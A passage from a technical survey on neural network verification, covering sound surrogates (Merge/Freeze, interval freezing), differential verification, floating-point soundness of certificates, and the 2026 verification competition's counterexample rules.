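| 1 in 1 million | 99.5% | 1.005 |

Suppose a developer gives the original a 50% chance of being safe before testing. If an unsafe original would fail on 1 input in 1,000, the 5,000 passes raise that probability to about 99%. If an unsafe original would fail on 1 input in 100,000, the same passes raise the probability only to 51%.

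The strength of the test evidence therefore depends on how often unsafe networks of this kind fail. Someone who has mostly seen networks with frequent failures can reasonably find 5,000 passes convincing. But developers usually repair the failures their tests find, often by retraining on similar inputs. Any remaining failures are likely to be ones these tests rarely reach, which puts the network closer to the bottom of the table.

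We can put the SoundnessBench results in the same form. The 2023 version of Marabou returned "holds" on all 20 vision-transformer queries without a planted counterexample and on 19 of the 20 with one. The ratio is 20/19, or about 1.05, so its "holds" verdict was almost worthless as evidence on these networks. The strong attacks found no counterexample in any of the 260 regions without a planted one, and they also found none in 206 of the 260 regions with one. That ratio is about 1.26, though it should be higher on ordinary networks.

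### Tests that an unsafe original would probably fail

A test is useful if an unsafe original is unlikely to pass it. Gradient search on the original is the obvious first choice. In the running example, a single search quickly finds the violation at the all-ones input, while 5,000 random tests usually miss it.

The search should include starting points far from the reference input. For the larger neural operators, these could be fields with a low stretch next to a high peak, because the frozen model omits the interaction between distant points. The smoothness limit allows such fields. On a grid of 64 points, neighbouring values can differ by up to about 0.23, so a field can rise from 0.1 to 5 in 21 steps and fall again in 21 more.

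Random tests are also more useful if they cover the region evenly by distance from the reference input. In the example, a tester could pick one random number between −1 and 1 and set all ten inputs to it. The original f fails on 1 in 7 of these tests, so 20 tests have about a 95% chance of finding a failure. Sampling each input independently takes about 307,000 tests to reach the same chance. Using one number for all the inputs works well here because f depends only on their mean, but for a real network the tester has to guess which inputs should vary together.

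Another check is to freeze the network at a different reference input and repeat the proof. Freezing f at the all-ones input gives

0.5 + 0.2m − 0.9 = −0.4 + 0.2m,

which is negative on the whole region, whereas the surrogate frozen at zero was always positive. Freezing the safe original f′ at the all-ones input gives 0.4 + 0.2m, which is still always positive. A verdict that changes with the reference input doesn't prove that the original is unsafe, but it does show that the frozen term affects the result. The extra computation is small, since the frozen positivity proofs in the neural operator study took at most 2.2 seconds each.

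The tests also need checking on networks whose true status is known. The benchmark in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the SoundnessBench method for this. Half of its 160 queries have a planted counterexample. If all of them did, a verifier that never certified anything would get a perfect score.

The frozen encoding could also be tested on Baheri and Laguna Peralta's ten small networks. Exact proofs show that two of them satisfy positivity, and the other eight have known violations. If the solver also proved positivity for the frozen versions of those eight, a frozen proof would be poor evidence about the original. If it proved positivity only for the two safe networks, the eight proofs on the larger networks would be stronger evidence, though ten small networks would give only a rough estimate of how reliable frozen proofs are.

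## How can a simplified network yield a certificate for the original?

A proof about a surrogate becomes a certificate for the original when combined with a proof of how the two networks' outputs are related. One way to get this is to simplify the network so that each change can only raise the output, or only lower it. Another is to prove an upper limit on the difference between the two outputs over the whole region and check that it is smaller than the margin by which the surrogate satisfies the property. Both methods require some analysis of the original network, but bounds on its neurons are often enough, and these take far less computation than an exact proof.

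### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

If the property is that the output is at most c, a proof for a surrogate also holds for the original as long as the surrogate's output is never below the original's. To build such a surrogate, *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu and colleagues) first labels each hidden neuron "inc" if raising its value raises the output, or "dec" if raising it lowers the output.

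Many neurons can both increase and decrease the output, because they feed it along several paths. Liu and colleagues split each of these into an inc copy and a dec copy. They start at the output, which counts as inc, and work backwards one layer at a time. Both copies keep the original neuron's incoming weights and constant, so both compute its value. The inc copy keeps the positive outgoing connections to inc neurons and the negative ones to dec neurons. The dec copy keeps the other outgoing connections.

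In one of the paper's examples, a neuron has a connection of weight 2 to an inc neuron, one of weight 4 to a dec neuron, and one of weight −1 to another inc neuron. The inc copy keeps only the connection of weight 2. The dec copy keeps the other two, because increasing the neuron's value lowers the output through both. The weight of 4 raises a dec neuron, and the weight of −1 lowers an inc neuron.

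The split network computes the same function as the original and has at most twice as many neurons. The 2019 method of Elboher and colleagues also separates positive from negative outgoing weights, so it can make the network four times as large before simplification begins.

### Merge and Freeze

Liu and colleagues then shrink the network with two operations, Merge and Freeze. The following small network reproduces the numbers in their example:

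v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1), v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2), y = 2v₁ + v₂,

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Both hidden neurons are inc. On the input (1, 1), v₁ is 1, v₂ is 3 and the original outputs 5.

Merge replaces two inc neurons in the same layer with one. The new neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection, the larger constant, and the sum of the outgoing weights. Here that gives

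y = 3 × ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2),

which is 15 on the input (1, 1). The merged neuron is never below either of the neurons it replaces, so the output can only rise. For two dec neurons, Merge takes the smaller weights and the smaller constant, which also raises the output. The argument requires the previous layer's values to be non-negative, because a larger weight on a negative value gives a smaller product. ReLU outputs always meet this condition, and shifting the network's inputs can make them meet it too.

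Freeze replaces a neuron with a constant, which is a proven upper bound on the neuron's value over the region if the neuron is inc and a proven lower bound if it is dec. In the example, v₁ lies between 0 and 2, so Freeze sets it to 2 and the surrogate becomes y = 4 + v₂. On the input (1, 1), this surrogate outputs 7, which is much closer to the original network's 5 than the 15 from Merge. The 4 becomes part of the next layer's constant, so the frozen neuron disappears from the network.

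The frozen encoding of Baheri and Laguna Peralta also replaces part of a network with a constant, but the constant is that part's value at a reference input. At the centre of this region, where both inputs are 0.5, v₁ equals 1. Freezing v₁ at that value gives the surrogate y = 2 + v₂.

| Network | Output at (1, 1) | Highest output on the region | "At most 9" (false of the original) | "At most 12" (true of the original) |
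|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 10 | violated at (1, 0) | holds |
| Freeze, v₁ at its upper bound | 7 | 10 | violated at (1, 0) | holds |
| Merge | 15 | 18 | violated | violated, but only on the surrogate |
| v₁ frozen at its central value | 5 | 8 | holds | holds |

The surrogate frozen at the centre matches the original on the input (1, 1), whereas Freeze is off by 2. But on the input (1, 0), the centre-frozen surrogate outputs 8 where the original outputs 10, so an exact solver run on it would "prove" the false limit of 9. Freeze can't lead to this mistake, because v₁ never exceeds the constant that replaces it.

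Liu and colleagues must compute the neurons' bounds before freezing any neurons. Simplifying an earlier layer can change a neuron's range, so a bound from the original network might not hold in the simplified one. They prove that they can still compute all the bounds once, on the original network, and then apply Merge and Freeze in any order. The final network is the same one they would get by freezing neurons first, from the last layer backwards, and then merging. In that order, the layers before a neuron are unchanged when they freeze it, so its original bound is valid.

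At each step, their tool estimates each neuron's value as the midpoint of its bounds and picks the neuron with the smallest estimate, assuming that it contributes least. It then estimates how much accuracy would be lost by freezing this neuron or by merging it with another of the same kind, and chooses whichever loses less. The tool also evaluates the shrinking network on inputs sampled beforehand. Once the network violates the property on one of them, the tool stops simplifying and starts verification.

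### Refining the network after a spurious counterexample

A surrogate built this way can still produce spurious counterexamples. For example, the Merge surrogate in the table outputs 18 at (1, 0), above the limit of 12, while the original outputs only 10.

The usual remedy is counterexample-guided refinement, which repeats a short loop:

1. Verify the surrogate. If the property holds, stop with a certificate for the original.
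2. Otherwise, replay the counterexample. If the original fails too, report the violation and stop.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, undo some of the simplification until the surrogate satisfies the property at that input, and return to step 1.

Liu and colleagues undo a Merge by splitting the merged neuron and a Freeze by restoring the original neuron. They choose the neuron whose simplified value is furthest from its true value at the spurious counterexample. A later Merge may depend on weights that an earlier one produced, so their tool records these dependencies and undoes a step only if no remaining step depends on it. This keeps every intermediate surrogate at or above the original.

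The loop must end because each round restores part of the original network and there are only finitely many simplification steps to undo. With a complete solver and enough time, it therefore always reaches a correct verdict. In the worst case, it rebuilds the whole original network, and the work on the surrogates is wasted.

Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse some of the solver's work on a surrogate after refining it. In their example, the output must not exceed 14. The surrogate outputs 16 at one input where the original outputs 9, so they split a merged neuron into its two parts. The solver had already shown that the surrogate has no violation while the merged neuron is active. If both parts were active, the merged neuron would be too, and the surrogate's output would be at least as high as the refined network's. The solver can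 therefore skip every case in which both parts are active, provided its other case splits match those in the earlier search.

They tested this on 1,080 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of two hours per query. Reusing the earlier results reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 (18.4%). It was faster on 188 queries but slower on 119, partly because bookkeeping took nearly 10% of the running time.

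### How much time simplification saves

Liu and colleagues compared the solver Marabou on its own with Marabou inside their loop. They ran 25 robustness queries at each of four perturbation limits on a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each query had a ten-hour time limit.

| Largest change per pixel | Solved by Marabou alone | Average time | Solved with simplification | Average time |
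|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 60 s | 25 | 100 s |
| 0.03 | 22 | 7,085 s | 25 | 972 s |
| 0.04 | 15 | 17,063 s | 25 | 2,458 s |
| 0.05 | 7 | 28,465 s | 20 | 8,057 s |

The largest saving was 86.3%, at a limit of 0.03. On the easiest queries, simplification made verification slower, because building the surrogate took more time than it saved. With another solver, Planet, the savings on this network ranged from 54.1% to 78.0%. On a photograph classifier with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, Marabou alone solved none of the 12 queries at either of the two largest limits, but solved 7 with simplification.

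A surrogate is useful only if the steps that make it sound don't make it too large. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons, the 2019 method produced surrogates that averaged between 684 and 887 hidden neurons, because it starts by increasing the network's size fourfold. Liu and colleagues' surrogates averaged 210 to 271. At the largest perturbation limit, their tool decided 886 of 900 queries, while the two versions of the older method decided 327 and 233.

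These comparisons use solvers that rely mainly on case splits. Liu and colleagues did not test their loop with bound-propagation tools, so the savings may not apply to the fastest verifiers of 2026. They also tested only fully connected ReLU networks. The method could extend to other activation functions that never decrease, such as tanh. But GELU, the usual choice in Fourier neural operators, falls slightly before it rises, so raising a neuron's input no longer has a consistent effect on the output.

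### Replacing a neuron with an interval

Replacing a neuron's value with a constant bound moves the output in one direction. Interval freezing, as we can call it, instead uses an interval that contains all of the neuron's possible values. This gives a range for the output, so it works for both upper and lower limits, and we don't have to sort neurons into inc and dec.

In the small network, v₁ lies between 0 and 2 and feeds the output with weight 2, so it contributes between 0 and 4. The interval version is

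y = v₂ + c, with c anywhere between 0 and 4.

This is an over-approximation, so a property that holds for every input and every allowed value of c also holds for the original.

The 2025 framework of Elboher and colleagues uses intervals in this way. It builds on CORA, a verification toolbox that removes neurons with similar ranges and adds their combined contribution to the next layer as an interval. Elboher and colleagues give two ways to pass the result to Marabou, neither of which requires a new kind of solver. One replaces each affected equation with two inequalities, so that y must lie between v₂ and v₂ + 4. The other treats c as an additional input to the network, with lower and upper limits.

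Their main aim is a proof that an independent program can check. This takes one proof about the simplified network and another that the result carries over to the original. They construct the second proof one layer at a time. The checker compares the remaining weights with those of the original and confirms that each interval equals the removed neurons' ranges multiplied by their outgoing weights. It can use exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors.

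Marabou produces the proof about the simplified network. The framework turns on proof production only after a faster run has returned UNSAT, which saves time on failed attempts. Elboher and colleagues expect the proofs to be shorter because a smaller network needs fewer case splits, but they have not measured this yet.

### Comparing the gap with the margin

Alternatively, a developer can keep a surrogate that can err in both directions and prove a bound on how far its output can be from the original's. As shown earlier, a proof carries over if the worst gap δ on the region is no larger than the margin (the margin rule). If the property requires the output to be at least c, the developer can find δ first and then use the verifier to prove the stricter property g(x) ≥ c + δ.

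Comparing two class scores requires twice the margin. Let t be the correct class and k a wrong one, and suppose each of the surrogate's scores is within δ of the original's. In the worst case, the original's correct score is lower by δ and its wrong score is higher by δ, so

fₜ(x) − fₖ(x) ≥ gₜ(x) − gₖ(x) − 2δ.

The surrogate's lead must therefore be greater than 2δ. With δ = 0.2, surrogate scores of 3.0 and 2.7 are not enough, because the original network's scores could be 2.8 and 2.9.

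The two scores are often both too high or both too low, and then 2δ is more than necessary. A verifier can instead bound the error in the lead, (gₜ − gₖ) − (fₜ − fₖ). For example, if freezing raises both scores by 0.2, the error in the lead is zero.

The statistical bounds described earlier can't serve as δ here, because they allow a small share of inputs to exceed the stated gap.

### Why separate output ranges are too loose

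Subtracting one network's output range from the other's gives a bound on the gap between them, but that bound can be very loose. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, illustrate this with the functions 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Their outputs lie in [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2]. Subtracting these ranges gives [−4.1, 4.1], but the true difference is 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1].

The subtraction does not account for the shared input, just as interval arithmetic does not on a single network. A verifier could keep the inputs equal by joining both networks into one that outputs their difference. But each approximation of a ReLU loses some of the dependence on the shared input, and the losses accumulate through the layers.

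Paulsen and colleagues tested this by using two single-network verifiers to try to prove that a network gives the same outputs as an identical copy. ReluVal, which can split the input region, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly could not prove it however long it ran. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

### Carrying the difference through the layers

ReluDiff performs differential verification by pairing each neuron in one network with the corresponding neuron in the other and bounding their difference at every layer. The difference is zero at the input.

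Consider a connection with weight w in the first network and w′ in the second, and let n and n′ be the values of the neurons it comes from. The difference that it passes on is

w′n′ − wn = w′(n′ − n) + (w′ − w)n.

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, scaled by the weight. The second is the new difference introduced by the change in weight. If the two networks are identical, both terms are zero at every layer.

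In one example, Paulsen and colleagues round the weights of a small network to whole numbers. The inputs are x₁, between 4 and 6, and x₂, between 1 and 5. Before activation, the first hidden neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ in the original and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the rounded copy. Subtracting the original expression from the rounded one gives 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Computing each neuron's range separately and then subtracting would give a range of −11.3 to 12.9.

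The ReLU's effect on the difference between the two neurons depends on which of them are active. If both are active, the difference stays the same; if both are inactive, it becomes 0; and if only the larger one is active, it shrinks but stays positive. Here either neuron can be active or inactive, so ReluDiff bounds the difference after activation between 0 and 1.1.

ReluDiff gives a range of −0.53 to 6.81 for the difference between the rounded network's output and the original's after two hidden layers. Subtracting the separate output ranges gives −25.76 to 22.93. If the range is still too wide, ReluDiff splits the input region and repeats the analysis. It splits along the input that most affects the difference between the networks, which may not be the one that most affects their outputs.

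Paulsen and colleagues ran ReluDiff on 842 properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and for recognising handwritten digits and human activities. It proved 745, while no other tool proved more than 413, and it was often ten to a hundred times faster than the others.

The method requires the two networks to have the same layout. Rounding the weights preserves the layout, as does pruning individual weights, which sets them to zero. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) also compares networks whose layers have different widths, by padding the narrower layer with zeros. Its tool, VeryDiff, can therefore handle a network from which pruning has removed whole neurons. A distilled student with a different number of layers from its teacher cannot be matched to it layer by layer in this way.

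VeryDiff describes each neuron's value in the two networks as a centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns between −1 and 1. Both networks share the unknowns that describe the input, so the tool tracks much of what their values have in common. It also keeps a third such description for the difference between the networks. When proving that two networks' outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other, VeryDiff had a median speed-up of more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools, and 4.5-fold in the ninth.

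Teuber and colleagues note that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a given distance is coNP-complete, so differential verification is as hard in the worst case as verifying one network. It is effective when the two networks have similar weights, because the differences it has to track are then small.

### How confident does the first network have to be?

Teuber and colleagues found that differential verification doesn't help to prove that two classifiers always choose the same class. When the first network's top two scores are almost equal, even a tiny difference between the networks' outputs could change the second network's choice. A bound on the difference is useful only when the gap between the first network's top two scores is larger than the bound.

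They therefore check agreement only where the first network is confident. Classifiers usually turn scores into confidences with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all classes. If class i has confidence p or more, its score zᵢ exceeds every other score zⱼ by at least

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(p / (1 − p)).

Dropping every class except i and j from the sum can only raise the confidence of class i, so e^(zᵢ) / (e^(zᵢ) + e^(zⱼ)) is still at least p. Rearranging this gives the inequality.

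At 90% confidence, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The 2δ rule then guarantees that the networks agree if no score differs by more than 1.09. At 99%, the lead is at least 4.6, so each score may differ by up to 2.29. At 50%, the guaranteed lead is ln 1 = 0, so the rule allows no difference in the scores.

With this condition, VeryDiff certified more than four times as many queries as α,β-CROWN. Teuber and colleagues report a median speed-up of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN in tests on pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The guarantee depends on the first network's confidence, so if that network is confidently wrong, the pruned one can be certified to make the same mistake.

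### The running example on smaller regions

The original f = 0.5 + 0.2m − 0.9m, where m is the mean of the ten inputs, is unsafe when the inputs range from −1 to 1, so no sound method can certify it there. But it is safe on smaller regions. Let each input lie between −r and r, so that m does too.

The surrogate g = 0.5 + 0.2m is at least 0.5 − 0.2r, and the gap is at most 0.9r. The margin rule proves that f is never negative if

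0.5 − 0.2r ≥ 0.9r,

which holds up to r = 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45.

Interval freezing replaces −0.9m with an unknown c between −0.9r and 0.9r. The lowest possible value of 0.5 + 0.2m + c is then 0.5 − 1.1r, which gives the same limit on r.

The true limit is higher. The two terms in m sum to −0.7m, so the lowest output is 0.5 − 0.7r, and f is safe up to r = 5/7, or about 0.71. The margin rule and interval freezing miss this because they add the worst cases of the two terms, even though 0.2m is lowest at m = −r and −0.9m is lowest at m = r. At r = 0.6, for example, f never drops below 0.08, but interval freezing gives a lower bound of −0.16, so the verdict is "unknown".

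When the term is frozen at zero, every proof with r above 0.71 reaches a conclusion that is false for the original network. The method appears to do much better because g is never negative for any r up to 2.5.

Case splits can recover part of the lost connection. Suppose the verifier divides the range of m into equal pieces and computes a new interval for c on each. On the piece from 0 to r, the lowest value of 0.2m is 0 instead of −0.2r, so the lower bound on the output rises to 0.5 − 0.9r.

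| Method | Proves safety up to r = |
|---|---|
| Margin rule, or one interval for the frozen term | 0.45 |
| Two pieces | 0.56 |
| Four pieces | 0.63 |
| Ten pieces | 0.68 |
| Both terms analysed together | 0.71 |

More pieces bring the limit closer to 0.71, but each piece needs its own proof. In a real network, many frozen terms may depend on the inputs in different ways, so the number of pieces can grow quickly.

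### A sound version of the frozen neural operator

Baheri and Laguna Peralta's frozen encoding could also use intervals. They don't report trying this, so what follows is derived from their formulas, not from experiments.

Their encoding replaces the output of the spectral path with a constant cᵢⱼ for each grid point i and channel j. A sound version would bound that output instead:

1. Find a lower and an upper bound for every value entering the layer. For the first layer, these follow from the limits on the admissible fields.
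2. Apply interval arithmetic to the spectral matrix S to get an interval for each cᵢⱼ.
3. Give the solver each cᵢⱼ as an unknown within its interval.
4. Bound the layer's outputs and repeat for the next layer.

The true output of the spectral path always lies in these intervals, so a proof of positivity would hold for the original network on that grid, in real-valued arithmetic. A grid of 64 points with 8 channels would add 512 unknowns per layer, but the solver would not need the 262,144 entries of the matrix S. Only the interval arithmetic uses them, and it needs just two passes over them.

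In the earlier four-point example, the original outputs u₁ + ½(u₁ − u₃) at the first point. If all the input values lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the spectral term ½(u₁ − u₃) lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The bypass term u₁ is at least 0.5, so the output is never negative. The same holds at the other points by symmetry, so non-negativity is certified for the original on that smaller range.

With values between 0.1 and 5, the spectral term ranges from −2.45 to 2.45, and the lower bound on the output is −2.35. The proof fails, which is correct because the original outputs negative values on this region.

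The eight larger networks in the study would have the same wide range of inputs, so many of their quick positivity proofs would probably become "unknown" results. Using the limit on how much neighbouring values differ could tighten the bounds. In the first layer, the spectral path's output is a linear function of the input field, so a linear solver could find its exact range over the admissible fields without case splits.

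Refinement would work here as well. After a spurious counterexample, the verifier could compute the true spectral output for that field and find the cᵢⱼ furthest from its true value. It would then replace that unknown with the exact row of S, which adds 512 terms in the example above. Repeating this could lead back to the full exact encoding, but a few rows might be enough for some properties.

Baheri and Laguna Peralta suggest giving the exact matrix to a bound-propagation tool. This might make interval freezing unnecessary, because the tool's linear bounds would keep some of the connection between the spectral path and the bypass path that separate intervals discard. Interval freezing would then be most useful with solvers like Z3, for which the large number of terms is itself an obstacle.

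## Does an exact certificate hold for the network as it runs?

An exact encoding computes the same function as the original network in real-valued arithmetic. The deployed network, however, runs on particular hardware and software that store each number with a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every operation. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and several other leading verifiers as assuming real-valued arithmetic throughout. Their certificates therefore apply to a surrogate for the deployed network, even when the encoding is exact.

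The network as it runs usually gives almost the same output as the exact model that was certified. But a certificate covers every input in a region, including any whose exact output is very close to the limit, and for those inputs a tiny error can push the actual output past the limit.

### One sum with two answers

A floating-point number has the form s × 2ᵉ, where the significand s has a fixed number of binary digits and the exponent e sets the scale. Double precision (float64) keeps 53 binary digits, single precision (float32) keeps 24, and half precision (float16) keeps 11. Because the number of digits is fixed, large numbers lie further apart than small ones. From 2⁵³ upwards, neighbouring double-precision numbers differ by at least 2, so 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2⁵³. The order of addition then changes the result:

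(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

In real-valued arithmetic, both sums equal 1.

A network layer adds up many terms, in an order that depends on the software and hardware. *TAO* (2025) lists three reasons why the same network can give different outputs: parallel sums that combine terms in varying orders, kernel fusion (merging several operations into one routine), and changes in scheduling. The number of inputs processed together can also affect the order.

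Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways of computing a convolution, a standard image-processing layer, in PyTorch. When they changed one input value by at most a millionth, the network's output fluctuated irregularly, although no ReLU switched state and in exact arithmetic the output would have followed a straight line. Each implementation had its own pattern of errors.

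They also found pairs of very similar images that the running network classified differently, although the complete verifier MIPVerify had certified that no such pair existed.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-valued network, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. If the order of operations varies between runs, a single input can produce several outputs, and all of them must satisfy the property.

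Many verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations, which helps make them theoretically sound, and running the verifier in exact arithmetic would do the same. Neither makes a verifier practically sound, because the bounds still describe the real-valued network.

Interval arithmetic shows the difference. A careful implementation rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On the sum above, it gives these results:

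- For (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, the first step gives the interval [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2], and the final result is [0, 2]. This contains both possible outputs, 0 and 1.
- For (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1, every step is exact, so the result is [1, 1]. This contains the real-valued answer but misses the 0 that a program using the other order returns.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the running program if the program always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. If the program may use any order, some choices of order in the verifier give bounds that miss a possible output. Every verifier they tested failed on some deployments.

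A verifier could instead look for the order of operations that gives the most extreme output, since intervals computed in that order would be sound on that side. But simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard. They expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order. Developers can enforce one with reproducible software libraries, but *TAO* notes that these reduce speed and take engineering effort.

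### How much does rounding matter on ordinary networks?

Murray tested this on three image classifiers, using a certifier that other researchers had formally verified for real-valued arithmetic. For each classifier, a search found 30 pairs of inputs that violated a certificate when the network ran in float32. The inputs in each pair were about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, while the usual robustness limits for these classifiers are between 0.141 and 0.3. A second search over ordinary test images found no false certificates at those limits.

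This result depends on the networks' rounding errors being small, which the certifier never checks. Murray also altered the weights of the three networks to make their rounding errors much larger, with little loss of accuracy. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images for the altered digit classifier, but at least 24 of those certificates were false for the network as it ran.

### One margin that survives rounding and one that does not

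The running example is f = 0.5 − 0.7m, where m is the mean of ten inputs. Suppose a program computes it as 0.5 minus the sum of ten products, each of which is 0.07 times one input. In the standard error model, which Murray uses, every operation returns the exact result multiplied by (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most u. The constant u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and 2⁻¹¹ for float16, or about 0.0005. (Results very close to zero also have a small absolute error, which is negligible here.)

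Each product passes through at most twelve roundings: one when the program stores the weight 0.07, one in the multiplication, and up to ten in the additions and subtractions. The constant 0.5 passes through at most ten. If every input lies between −r and r, the program's output therefore differs from f by at most

E = 0.7r[(1 + u)¹² − 1] + 0.5[(1 + u)¹⁰ − 1] ≈ u(8.4r + 5).

This bound holds for every order of addition. The transfer rule for surrogates applies here too, with E as the gap. If an exact proof shows that f never drops below a margin γ, and γ is at least E, then the program's output is never negative.

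| Range of each input | Proven minimum of f | E in float32 | E in float16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.0000006, so the property holds | 0.0049, so the property holds |
| −0.714 to 0.714 | 0.0002 | 0.0000007, so the property holds | 0.0054, so the proof does not carry over |

In the last case, the program can fail. When all ten inputs are 1462/2048 (about 0.7139), which float16 stores exactly, the true value of f is about 0.0003. The program returns about −0.0003 if it starts at 0.5 and subtracts the products one at a time, rounding after each step, and exactly 0 if it sums the products before subtracting the total from 0.5.

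The first program gives a negative output for at least one input, and the second never does. Both implement the same real-valued function, and the exact proof that f is at least 0.0002 is correct.

The bound can also be too cautious. The failing program's error is about 0.0006, roughly a ninth of E. A proof with a margin of 0.003 would not carry over to float16, because the margin is smaller than E, even if no program ever violated the property.

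### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

Since different programs can disagree about the same input, anyone who replays a counterexample has to choose a program. Ladner and colleagues describe the rules that the annual verification competition introduced in 2026:

1. The input must satisfy the region's constraints exactly, with no tolerance.
2. The organisers run the network in a fixed reference environment, version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. ONNX is a common file format for neural networks, and the runtime is a program that executes them.
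3. If the reference output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "holds" is wrong.
4. If the output is within 0.0001 of a violation, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The organisers don't penalise the tool that found it, but they don't use it against tools that answered "holds".

A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150, so these rules can have a large effect on a tool's score.

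Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose a network returns its input x, the allowed inputs are x ≤ 1, and a violation is any output of 1.00001 or more. No allowed input produces a violation, so "holds" is correct. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.00005 would also be allowed, and its output is a violation, so "violated" would count as correct too.

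Under the new rules, when an output falls just short of a violation, two contradictory answers can still both go unpenalized, but that output no longer counts as proof that the property fails.

The reference program also rounds its results, so it cannot establish what the real-valued network does. The organisers acknowledge that counterexamples extremely close to the limit may be classified differently on another system. In principle, a correct proof about the real-valued network could be penalised if rounding pushed the reference output just past the limit, as in the float16 example.

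### What the competition's incorrect results show

Ladner and colleagues report how many incorrect results each tool gave on the main track's 3,373 queries, counting missing counterexamples as incorrect.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

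The table is a poor ranking of soundness because it combines false "holds" verdicts with violations that a tool reported but failed to document properly. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The ACAS Xu results fit this explanation, since other tools found 47 violations there, while Agate received 46 penalties and had no counterexample accepted. Recording the wrong input for a real violation is much less dangerous than certifying an unsafe network.

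SobolBox's two errors may be false "holds" verdicts, which are the dangerous kind. Both occurred on a benchmark of image-generating networks, where the leading tools found 12 violations and SobolBox found 10. Two false "holds" verdicts would explain the difference, and SobolBox's author had warned that its "holds" verdicts are unsound. The table doesn't give the cause of any error, so we can't tell from it how many came from rounding.

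The other five tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had no incorrect results. This is encouraging but doesn't prove they are sound, because false "holds" verdicts can go unnoticed on benchmarks without known answers.

### Adding a rounding bound to the certificate

The calculation for the running example covers a single layer. Murray extends this approach to deep networks using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast an output can change.

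The usual check uses the lead m(x), which is the predicted class's score at an input x minus a competing class's score. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for this lead, and let ε be the largest allowed distance from x. If m(x) > Lε for every competing class, no allowed change to x can alter the prediction, at least in real-valued arithmetic.

A larger L cannot account for rounding, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the real-valued L and bounds the rounding error separately. Write m̂ for the lead in the running program. For any input x′ within ε of x, the argument has three steps:

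- The program's lead at x′ is below the real-valued lead there by at most E_ball, a rounding bound for the whole region.
- The real-valued lead at x′ is below the real-valued lead at x by at most Lε.
- The real-valued lead at x is below the program's lead there by at most E_ctr, a rounding bound for that one input.

The prediction is certified if

m̂(x) − Lε − E_ctr − E_ball > 0.

For example, if the program's lead is 0.5, Lε is 0.3 and the two rounding bounds are 0.05 each, subtracting Lε and both bounds from the lead leaves 0.1, so the certificate holds. If the rounding bounds are 0.12 each, the result is −0.04 and the certifier cannot issue a certificate.

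Murray computes the rounding bounds layer by layer. The bound D on the error after each layer follows the rule

D_new = αD_old + β.

Here α limits how much the layer can magnify an error from earlier layers, and β is the new rounding error that the layer introduces. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format, since the error model fails if one does. The bounds hold for any order of addition within a layer's weighted sums, so they avoid the main difficulty that Szász and colleagues identified for intervals.

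Before deployment, developers can tighten the bounds by also running the network in float64 and measuring how much the float32 values differ from the float64 ones. The bounds remain sound because the float64 run has its own proven error bound. The table shows how many test inputs Murray's method certified for networks running in float32.

| Network | Real-valued check | With rounding bounds | With float64 measurements |
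|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 network lost far more certificates than the 62-class EMNIST network, although both have the same architecture. Murray traces this to the size of the inputs relative to ε. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, which is 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for EMNIST.

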